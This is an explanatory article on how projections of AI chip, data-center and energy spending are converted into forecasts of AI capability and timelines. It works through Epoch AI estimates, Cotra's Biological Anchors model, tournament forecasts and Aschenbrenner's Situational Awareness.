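# AI infrastructure spending projections as inputs to forecasts of AI capability and timelines

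## How a spending path becomes a forecast of AI capability

AI infrastructure spending projections are estimates of how much companies and governments will spend on AI chips, data centers and electricity supply over the coming years. Investors use them to judge companies. Researchers also use them to forecast AI capability, because developers have built each generation of leading AI models with far more computing power ("compute") than the last, and the models have become more capable as they have done so. Since this spending pays for compute, researchers can convert a spending projection, in several steps, into a projection of what AI systems will be able to do and when.

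The conversions are much the same in nearly every forecast. A year's spending, multiplied by price-performance (how much compute one dollar buys), gives that year's new compute, which joins the stock already installed. An AI developer controls some share of the stock, devotes part of that share to training one model, and keeps it running for some months. Better methods let the same hardware achieve more, so the forecaster scales the result up for algorithmic progress. In symbols:

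- new compute = spending × price-performance
- training compute = stock × lab's share × share for one run × duration × utilization
- effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work. Forecasters disagree most about the last rule, which converts effective compute into a level of ability or a date.

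### From dollars to chips

Researchers count the compute that goes into one model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They count hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that dominated AI purchases in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, converts a chip to H100e by dividing its specified rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion a second, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two H100e.

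The dollar figures in the news are usually capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends in a year on lasting assets, and only part of it buys AI hardware. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the chip supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that AI servers took 55 percent of Microsoft's capex in 2024 but 33 percent of Amazon's. Dividing total capex by the price of a chip therefore overestimates how much compute a company bought.

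Estimates of price-performance vary. Epoch AI adds up the processing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. By that measure, a dollar bought 49 percent more processing power each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. *AI in 2030*, an earlier Epoch AI report from September 2025, put the rate at 30 percent a year, and Dean uses roughly 40. Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a rate measured over a short period depends on which period is chosen. The newest figure also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, and it prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which raises those chips' measured price-performance.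 A rate of 40 percent a year is a reasonable middle value, though probably a little low for the last three years.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures sum to about $120 billion of AI chip sales in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, 1.6 times as much. Each dollar bought on average 1.9 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2024, so buyers got roughly three times as much new compute (1.6 × 1.9).

### Yearly spending, the compute stock and one training run

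Yearly spending, the compute stock and the size of a training run are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. Yearly spending is a flow of dollars. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI capex in 2026 approaches $1 trillion at an annual rate. The compute stock is an amount of hardware. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take two. The size of a training run is a number of operations. Dean puts OpenAI's largest run of 2024 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the work of 100,000 H100s over four months. According to Epoch AI, frontier runs, which produce the most capable models, use only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while they last.

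Spending, the stock of AI compute and the compute used in frontier training runs also grow at different rates. Capex at the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, has been rising about 70 percent a year. The stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Over four years, those rates compound to factors of about 8, 120 and 400. A growth rate for "AI compute" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the three it describes.

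The stock of compute grows faster than spending, partly because chips improve and partly because purchases accumulate, so it grows even when spending is flat. Suppose purchases of compute have grown 3.4-fold each year for a long while and reached 100 units in the latest year. Earlier purchases add about 42, for a stock of 142. If spending then stays flat while price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold each year, the same money buys 140 units next year and 196 the year after. After five years the stock is near 1,675, almost twelve times its starting size. If chips also stopped improving, it would still grow 4.5-fold. (Both figures ignore chips that wear out or become too costly to run.) The slowdown is still severe, because growth at the old pace would have multiplied the stock more than 400 times over the same five years. With flat spending and improving chips, the stock's growth falls from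 a doubling in the first year toward 1.4-fold a year.

Estimating a single model's training compute from the stock takes several more factors. For a fictional model that trains from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumes that the world stock averages 18 million H100e, that the leading lab has 9 percent of it, and that the lab uses 40 percent of its chips for training, which comes to 648,000 H100e. Dean counts training compute in 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 10^15 of these a second. Eight months at 30 percent utilization give 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure in his table.

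The 40 percent figure is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. Labs also need chips to serve customers ("inference") and to run research experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the research portion in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. Dean puts experiments at only 4 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute and training runs at 40 percent. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an experiment and a training run, but any error in the 40 percent changes the estimate of training compute proportionally. There is less room for disagreement about how long runs last, since frontier runs seem to have settled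 at around two months.

### How long a hundredfold increase takes

Dean projects that the leading lab's compute spending will grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, the lab's compute grows by a factor of 2.4 × 1.4, or about 3.4, a year. In one passage he uses 1.5 for price-performance, but only 1.4 reproduces his result. A hundredfold increase in compute then takes ln(100) / ln(2.4 × 1.4), or about 3.8 years.

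If spending grows only 1.2 times a year, compute grows 1.68 times and the wait is 8.9 years. With flat spending, compute grows only through chip improvement and the wait is 13.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for the lower and higher estimates of price-performance.

| Yearly growth in spending | Price-performance 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.49× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 4.0 years | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
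| 1.2× | 10.4 years | 8.9 years | 7.9 years |
| None | 17.6 years | 13.7 years | 11.5 years |

The dispute over price-performance changes the projected date of the hundredfold increase by a few months while spending grows fast, but by six years once spending stops growing. The calculation assumes that the lab's available compute tracks its yearly spending and that a constant fraction goes to the largest run. A lab could therefore reach the hundredfold increase sooner for a single model by taking chips away from other work.

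Dean also reaches 3.4 by multiplying two other growth rates. He projects that the world's stock of compute grows 2.25 times a year and the leading lab's share of it 1.5 times. Both calculations describe the same chips, but the second makes clear, as the dollar figures do not, that a lab's compute cannot outgrow the world's indefinitely, because its share cannot exceed 100%.

Spending can also change faster than the other inputs. A board can cancel next year's data centers in one meeting, whereas a new chip generation takes years to develop, and algorithmic gains come mostly from many small improvements that add up. In Epoch AI's sales figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $15.5 billion at its end, while price-performance hardly changed. Spending then grew 2.5-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after. Epoch AI also finds that growth in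 quarterly additions of computing capacity slowed, from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since.

Investment in AI infrastructure could fall as abruptly as it rose. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Isabel Juniewicz projected in June 2026 that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the buildout would depend on reserves, lenders and shareholders. If investors pulled back, existing contracts and half-finished buildings would slow the decline for a while, and *AI in 2030* treats spending plans as consistent with the trend until 2028.

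### From compute to capability

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs a third of the FLOP for the same result, forecasters say effective compute has tripled. In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that hardware improves 1.5 times a year, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times. The product is 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound. For algorithms alone, they cite estimates of up to 6 times a year.

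Spending matters less when algorithmic progress is this fast. If algorithmic progress of 3 times a year is added to the worked example, a hundredfold gain in effective compute takes 2.0 years with fast-growing spending and 3.2 years with flat spending, instead of 3.8 and 13.7. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even without investment growth, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Their estimate applies to abilities that already exist and is less useful for predicting when new ones will arrive.

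The comparison assumes that algorithmic progress continues when compute growth slows, but it may not. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips, and the largest gains often come from methods that let them use more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into their model. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the flat-spending case above would take about 7.2 years rather than 3.2. The effect of a spending shortfall therefore depends largely on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, and the evidence on this is still limited.

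Forecasters have used several rules for the final step. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down, estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy and in which year somebody could first afford it. The affordability estimate combines the price of compute, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an efficiency gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. This is well below the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues now call conservative. Whitfill and colleagues instead model the length of task that AI systems can complete as growing in proportion to compute growth, with no threshold.

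*AI in 2030* extrapolates test scores instead. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scores had recently risen about 14 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points above its predecessor GPT-4o. Training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores across models. Epoch AI does not claim to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, since nobody knows how much compute that takes or whether existing tests would detect it. The compute a model uses when answering questions further complicates forecasts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, attribute much of the past year's progress to techniques applied after initial training, including giving a model more compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

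### Assumed and calculated spending

Most forecasters choose a spending path and feed it into the steps above. Genewein and colleagues extend the past decade's growth of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI extends the growth in training costs, at two to three times a year, and then checks whether the developers' revenue could cover them. Dean starts from limits on how fast factories can expand chip packaging and memory production, and adds a revenue projection to see whether the leading lab could pay. These checks can show that a path is impossible, but the path does not respond to what happens in the forecast, so if the models disappoint in 2027, projected spending for 2028 stays the same.

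Other researchers calculate spending inside the model. Simulated investors look ahead and choose how much to spend based on expected returns, which depend on AI's ability to do paid work. Spending therefore rises with progress and falls when AI disappoints, but this approach requires further assumptions about how much work AI can take over and how rationally investors respond. The results can be far from anything yet observed. In a simplified model that Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, a large enough training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of AI investment soon reaches double-digit percentages of world output. Epoch AI puts actual AI capex in 2026 at almost 1 percent of world output.

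## Biological Anchors: a spending ceiling of one percent of GDP

Forecasters who extend a recent growth rate of AI spending soon arrive at sums that nobody could pay. OpenAI researchers published an influential trend of this kind in 2018, estimating that the compute used to train the most demanding AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5-fold a year.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated what it would cost to stay on that trend. They used the rental price of Google's AI chips, about $520 for 10^20 FLOP. At that price, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million to train. The cost would have matched that of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, by October 2022 ($3.5 billion) and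 that of the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 ($13 billion). In June 2026, training one model would have cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

Cheaper chips would have postponed this only slightly. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would have moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Compute on the trend line doubles about seven times in two years, so one doubling of compute per dollar in that time makes little difference. Chip supply would have set a limit at about the same point, because by the end of 2025 a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years.

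Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. They were right about the trend, but their wider expectation that progress would come to rely less on growing compute has held up less well. According to Epoch AI, training compute has kept growing rapidly, mostly because developers spent more. A forecast covering several decades therefore needed to assume that spending would rise quickly for years and then slow.

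### Matching affordable compute to required compute

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, included such a path in her 2020 forecast, which became known as Biological Anchors. Nobody had trained a transformative AI system, so she used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 methods. She considered six hypotheses. One sets the requirement equal to the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another sets it equal to all the computation that took place over evolution. A third starts from the amount of information in the human genome. The other three start from the brain's processing power and differ in how far ahead the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years.

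Cotra weighted the hypotheses and combined them into a single probability distribution. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap between the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 and the projected requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude.

The requirement falls as algorithms improve, while the compute that the richest developer can buy rises:

- affordable compute = spending on the largest run × compute per dollar
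- required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gain from algorithmic progress

The chance that somebody can afford transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of compute that is affordable in that year. Cotra's 2020 inputs, in 2020 dollars, were as follows.

| Input | Value in 2025 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | Doubles every two years at first, up to 1% of the leading economy's GDP |
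| GDP of the leading economy | | Grows 3% a year |
| Compute per dollar | 4 × 10^17 FLOP | Doubles every 2.5 years |
| Compute requirement | | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis |

Alexander reported the results in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Where the spending inputs came from

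To reach $1 billion in 2025, spending on the largest run had to double about every six months, which Cotra thought consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. For later years she worked backwards from what a company could raise. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning at length. The largest technology companies held $50 to $100 billion in cash, and their market value was about ten times that. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project as lucrative as transformative AI, and could put hundreds of billions of dollars into one by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments might make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending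 must double every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5.

For the ceiling, Cotra looked at two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. She set the most that anyone would spend on one training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Her figures average 0.3 and 0.9 percent a year, close to the peaks of 0.4 and 0.8 percent that Epoch AI gives. (Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2 percent a year, which is probably much too high.)

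The ceiling is generous. A single run at 1 percent of GDP would cost more than Apollo did in its most expensive year, and by Cotra's ratio the project around that run would cost 2 to 10 percent of GDP. The ceiling applies only to a single run, not to total AI capex, which has already passed 1 percent of American GDP. A frontier run uses only a few percent of the installed compute.

### When spending reaches the ceiling

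American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 percent annual growth, 1 percent of GDP comes to $243 billion in 2025. Spending on a single training run starts at $1 billion that year, 7.9 doublings below the ceiling. Spending grows by 0.5 doublings a year and the ceiling by 0.043, so spending reaches the ceiling after 7.9 / (0.5 − 0.043), or about 17 years. That is 2042, when one run would cost about $400 billion. With the 2.5-year doubling time, spending reaches the ceiling in 2047. In Cotra's version, growth slows as spending nears the ceiling, so the slowdown is more gradual than in this calculation.

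Until spending reaches the ceiling, the compute a developer can buy for one training run grows about 1.9-fold a year, because spending grows about 1.4-fold and compute per dollar about 1.3-fold. After that, growth slows to about 1.4-fold a year. How quickly spending reached the ceiling then makes no difference, so a developer who reached it in 2032 can buy the same compute in 2050 as one who reached it in 2042. Slower spending growth matters a great deal, however, if spending never reaches the ceiling.

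Almost all further growth in effective compute then has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole forecast rested on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, continuing indefinitely. Alexander found this odd because every forecast has background assumptions, but the objection has some force for the decades after 2042. Algorithmic progress contributes about as much as chips do in those years, and Cotra's estimate of it turned out to be the weaker of the two.

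### The tournament forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions corresponded to Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left the compute requirement unchanged.

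| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar's changes to the inputs moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090 and lowered the chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute by 2050 from about 46 to about 20 percent. The change to the doubling time of spending had the largest effect. Even the most aggressive set of forecasts, taken from the ends of the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, gave a median of about 2065.

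The superforecasters themselves did not believe these dates. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, compared with about 35 percent from Cotra's model with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as world GDP growing by more than 15 percent within one year.

Many of the forecasters had multiplied current training costs by a modest factor. They argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that training text for language models was running short. Those who expected more spending reasoned from company budgets and past megaprojects, as Cotra had.

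The superforecasters' cost of $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years, would reach about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million and that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. The cost of the largest runs therefore passed the superforecasters' 2050 level about 25 years early. On the same estimates, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was two or three times too high, although she expected the most expensive runs to remain unpublished.

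### Assumed growth and actual growth

Alexander takes his comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 used Epoch AI's data to update Tom Davidson's takeoff model. Davidson had taken over Cotra's method for the compute requirement, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In Alexander's summary, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. Compute itself contributed 3.6 of that and algorithms 3.0. (The two figures of 3.6 match by coincidence.)

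The table compares the yearly growth after 2025 implied by Cotra's 2020 inputs with recent estimates. The spending estimate is the one Genewein and colleagues use.

| Factor | Cotra, from 2025 | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4×, then 1.03× at the ceiling | 2.5× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.3× to 1.5× |
| Length of training runs | Not modeled | 1.4× since 2020 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.4× | 3× |

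The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra underestimated by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 every year. Alexander judges her spending forecast to be close, but the table makes it look worse because it covers only the years after 2025. Before then, she projected that spending would grow fourfold a year, which was too fast.

Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020 and accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Alexander counts run length as a factor that Cotra ignored. But she priced a run at the cost of renting the chips, which doubles when the run lasts twice as long, so her spending input already includes longer runs. Run length is a separate factor only if spending is measured as the price of the hardware.

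The same distinction matters when comparing her path with the cost of data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware of the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in 2030 if the current trend continues. If its owner writes it off over four years and a training run occupies it for two months, the run accounts for about $8 billion of that cost. Cotra's path gives $5.7 billion for the same year. If the cost of a run instead grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4.5's $400 million, it would reach about $39 billion in 2030.

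Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a vague, general goal to lag behind progress on a test that researchers could optimize for directly. But later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet rate was little more than half the actual rate.

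Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also argued that her forecast was overconfident because she used single values instead of ranges for price and algorithmic trends. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her own sensitivity tests gave less than a 10 percent chance of timelines as short as today's median forecast.

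### Whether spending explains the late date

A simplified version of the model shows how much each assumption matters. It replaces the distribution of compute requirements with a single value, chosen so that Cotra's 2020 inputs give 2052, and assumes that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year. Between 2025 and 2052, spending contributes 9 doublings of effective compute, cheaper chips 11 and better algorithms 10, for a total increase of about a billionfold. The table shows when the same increase is reached under other assumptions.

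| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Spending grows 2.5× a year up to the ceiling | 2052 |
| Spending doubles every two years with no ceiling | 2049 |
| Spending follows the superforecasters' path | 2064 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 2037 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year and spending grows 2.5× up to the ceiling | 2036 |

Faster spending growth leaves the date unchanged because spending reaches the ceiling long before 2052 anyway. The ceiling itself accounts for about three years. Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 15 years, although the simplified version probably exaggerates this because it puts no limit on how far algorithms can improve. The superforecasters' path delays the date by 12 years because it never gets near the ceiling. This is why the doubling time of spending could matter most in the tournament exercise and still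 explain almost none of why Cotra's forecast was so late.

In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra became less confident that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025, yet she moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her estimate of compute per dollar had risen more than ninefold, partly because newer chips were better and partly because large companies paid less than she had assumed.

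The answer depends on the compute requirement. If it is low enough for developers to meet before the 2040s, spending is still growing when they meet it, and faster growth brings that date forward. Hadshar also cautions that for some values of the requirement, the other inputs hardly matter.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgment that 2024 systems could already automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks, which cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP.

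The way Cotra modeled spending may also have contributed to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. Her spending input covers only the largest training run, and algorithms in her model improve at the same rate however much companies spend on research. If labs' experiments outside their final training runs produced part of the threefold yearly gain, a forecast based on total research spending would have included some of the progress she missed.

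## Situational Awareness: the trillion-dollar cluster and the government project

Cotra's spending path reaches its ceiling in the 2040s. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote after leaving OpenAI (2024), puts the ceiling at about 2030. Aschenbrenner thinks that by 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, by 2030. He uses his spending path to support both dates and to argue that the United States government will end up running AGI development.

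### Two spending paths

Aschenbrenner starts from the compute used to train leading models, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he applies this growth to the largest training cluster, the group of connected chips on which a developer trains a model. He begins with the cluster behind GPT-4, which outside analysts put at about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and projects tenfold growth every two years. He also projects that total AI investment worldwide, including chips that serve customers, will double every year.

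| Year | Largest cluster | Its cost | Its power | World AI investment that year | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100e | $500 million | 10 MW | | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
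| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

Aschenbrenner projects that total investment will grow more slowly than the largest cluster because he expects a few leading labs to take a rising share of the world's chips.

Aschenbrenner counts what a cluster costs to build. The usual figure of about $100 million for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rent, and he objects that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months. He estimates about $25,000 for an H100 and about another $25,000 per GPU for the rest of the site, so a cluster of 100,000 costs $5 billion. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. He assumes that price-performance improves 35 percent a year, which over six years lowers the cost to about $830 billion, close to his round figure of $1 trillion. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for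 2023 to 2025, the cost would fall to about $460 billion.

If the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster is spread over four years, a two-month training run accounts for about $42 billion. The recent trend in training costs implies a similar figure for 2030, $39 billion, so the cluster is less extreme than it sounds.

### From spending to AGI by 2027

*From GPT-4 to AGI* measures AI progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Aschenbrenner compares the improvement in models to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He argues that a similar increase in effective compute by the end of 2027 would produce a similar jump in ability.

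Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to supply about two factors of ten in effective compute between 2023 and 2027. He considers two more from larger clusters "very likely", which would require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considers three plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more. His best guess for the total is five, so his central forecast depends on the $100 billion cluster, the less certain of the two. He also expects a gain from "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, time to think and the ability to work alone. He puts this at roughly the size of the other two gains but does not convert it into compute.

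*Situational Awareness* puts growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency at half a factor of ten a year each, which gives four factors of ten in four years. If spending had stayed flat, chips improving 35 percent a year would have added only 0.13 factors of ten a year, and the same gain would have taken 6.3 years with algorithmic progress unchanged. If algorithmic progress had also slowed in proportion to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it would have taken about 15 years.

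Aschenbrenner also uses the spending path to argue that AGI should come either soon or not for a long time. He thinks a cluster of $100 billion to $1 trillion is near the limit of what companies can afford, and that after that, spending can grow only with GDP, at about 2 percent a year. Even if chips kept improving 35 percent a year, training compute would then grow by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5. He expects chip and algorithmic gains to slow as well. If the current scale-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI may therefore be far off.

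### Who would pay

Aschenbrenner devotes much of his spending chapter to whether the United States could build such clusters. On whether anyone would pay for them, he argues that revenue will justify each step. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Extending this trend, he expected a large company such as Microsoft or Google to reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. As an illustration, he calculated that Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year if a third of Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on.

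Aschenbrenner reasons that GPT-4's revenue covered the cost of its cluster, and that investors who have seen one tenfold increase pay off will finance the next before its revenue arrives. For spending beyond $100 billion, he argues from wages. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that replaced even a small share of them could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. If companies still held back, he expects the government to pay for reasons of national security.

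*Situational Awareness* also cites precedents for investment on this scale. Telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 came to about 40 percent of a year's GDP, which would be about $11 trillion in the United States today. The AI investment it projects adds up to about $16 trillion from 2024 to 2030. Both earlier booms ended in crashes, so they are better evidence that investors will spend such sums than that the investments will be profitable.

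The argument from wages can seem circular because investors must finance the trillion-dollar cluster before they know whether it will produce AI that can replace workers. But Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will probably need a cluster of about $100 billion or less, in which case investors would have seen AGI before anyone asked them for a trillion dollars. This reply is weakest if the $100 billion cluster disappoints, because more compute would then be necessary and investors would have the least reason to pay for it.

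DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that performed near the frontier with a fraction of the computation, could also have discouraged investors, but spending kept rising. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how R1 led some to doubt that AI progress still depended on very large data centers.

### The path against the record

Total investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales reached $120 billion in 2024, which implies total investment well above the $150 billion he projected, since he assumed that close to half of the money goes to things other than chips. For 2026 he projected about $500 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost $1 trillion is going into data centers worldwide, the level he expected in 2027.

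The largest cluster fell behind Aschenbrenner's path and then caught up. In mid-2025, the largest cluster that any developer had acknowledged using for one training run had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, at most about half the 300,000 on his path. By September 2026, the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which is close to the 1 GW on his path. However, a large data center does not necessarily devote all its chips to one training run. If frontier runs use 2.5 percent of installed compute, as Epoch AI estimates, a run at the end of 2025 used 300,000 to 400,000 H100e, somewhat below the roughly 500,000 on his path.

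The extra investment has mostly bought chips for serving customers, for experiments and for competing labs, so it gives little reason to shift Aschenbrenner's forecast to an earlier AGI date. He had already expected most chips to end up serving customers.

Revenue at first ran slightly behind the projection in *Situational Awareness*. Microsoft reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year in January 2025, but OpenAI reached $10 billion only around June of that year. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Doubling every six months from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024 gives $64 billion for August 2026, so Anthropic, the fastest-growing lab, has kept to the original trend even though it missed the $100 billion milestone.

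Investors have so far paid well before the revenue arrived, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The next step is harder, because Juniewicz projected that the largest technology companies would soon spend more on data centers than their operations bring in.

### The far end of the path

Spending must grow 68 percent a year to go from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, which is about how fast the hyperscalers' spending has grown recently. The 2030 figure equals roughly 7 percent of today's world output. Aschenbrenner calculates that the chips would need four times the present leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. TSMC would have to build dozens of factories at about $20 billion each, and he worries that it will not try. By his account, an overshoot of this size would matter less for the date of AGI than for what follows, since he expects the trillion-dollar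 cluster to train superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. The 2030 cluster would use 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of American production, and he proposed to supply it with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas for 150 to 250 GW, depending on the type of power plant. He estimated that 100 GW would require 1,200 new wells, which 40 more rigs could drill in ten months if each completed three wells a month. Gas plants for 100 GW would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. By his own figures, 1,200 wells would supply only about 83 GW even with the most efficient plants, but that is a small error for such a rough calculation.

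Turbine supply proved a much bigger problem than gas supply. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, delivery times for the largest gas turbines reached six years, and manufacturers sold out their production through 2027. With a six-year wait, a turbine ordered now would arrive in 2032.

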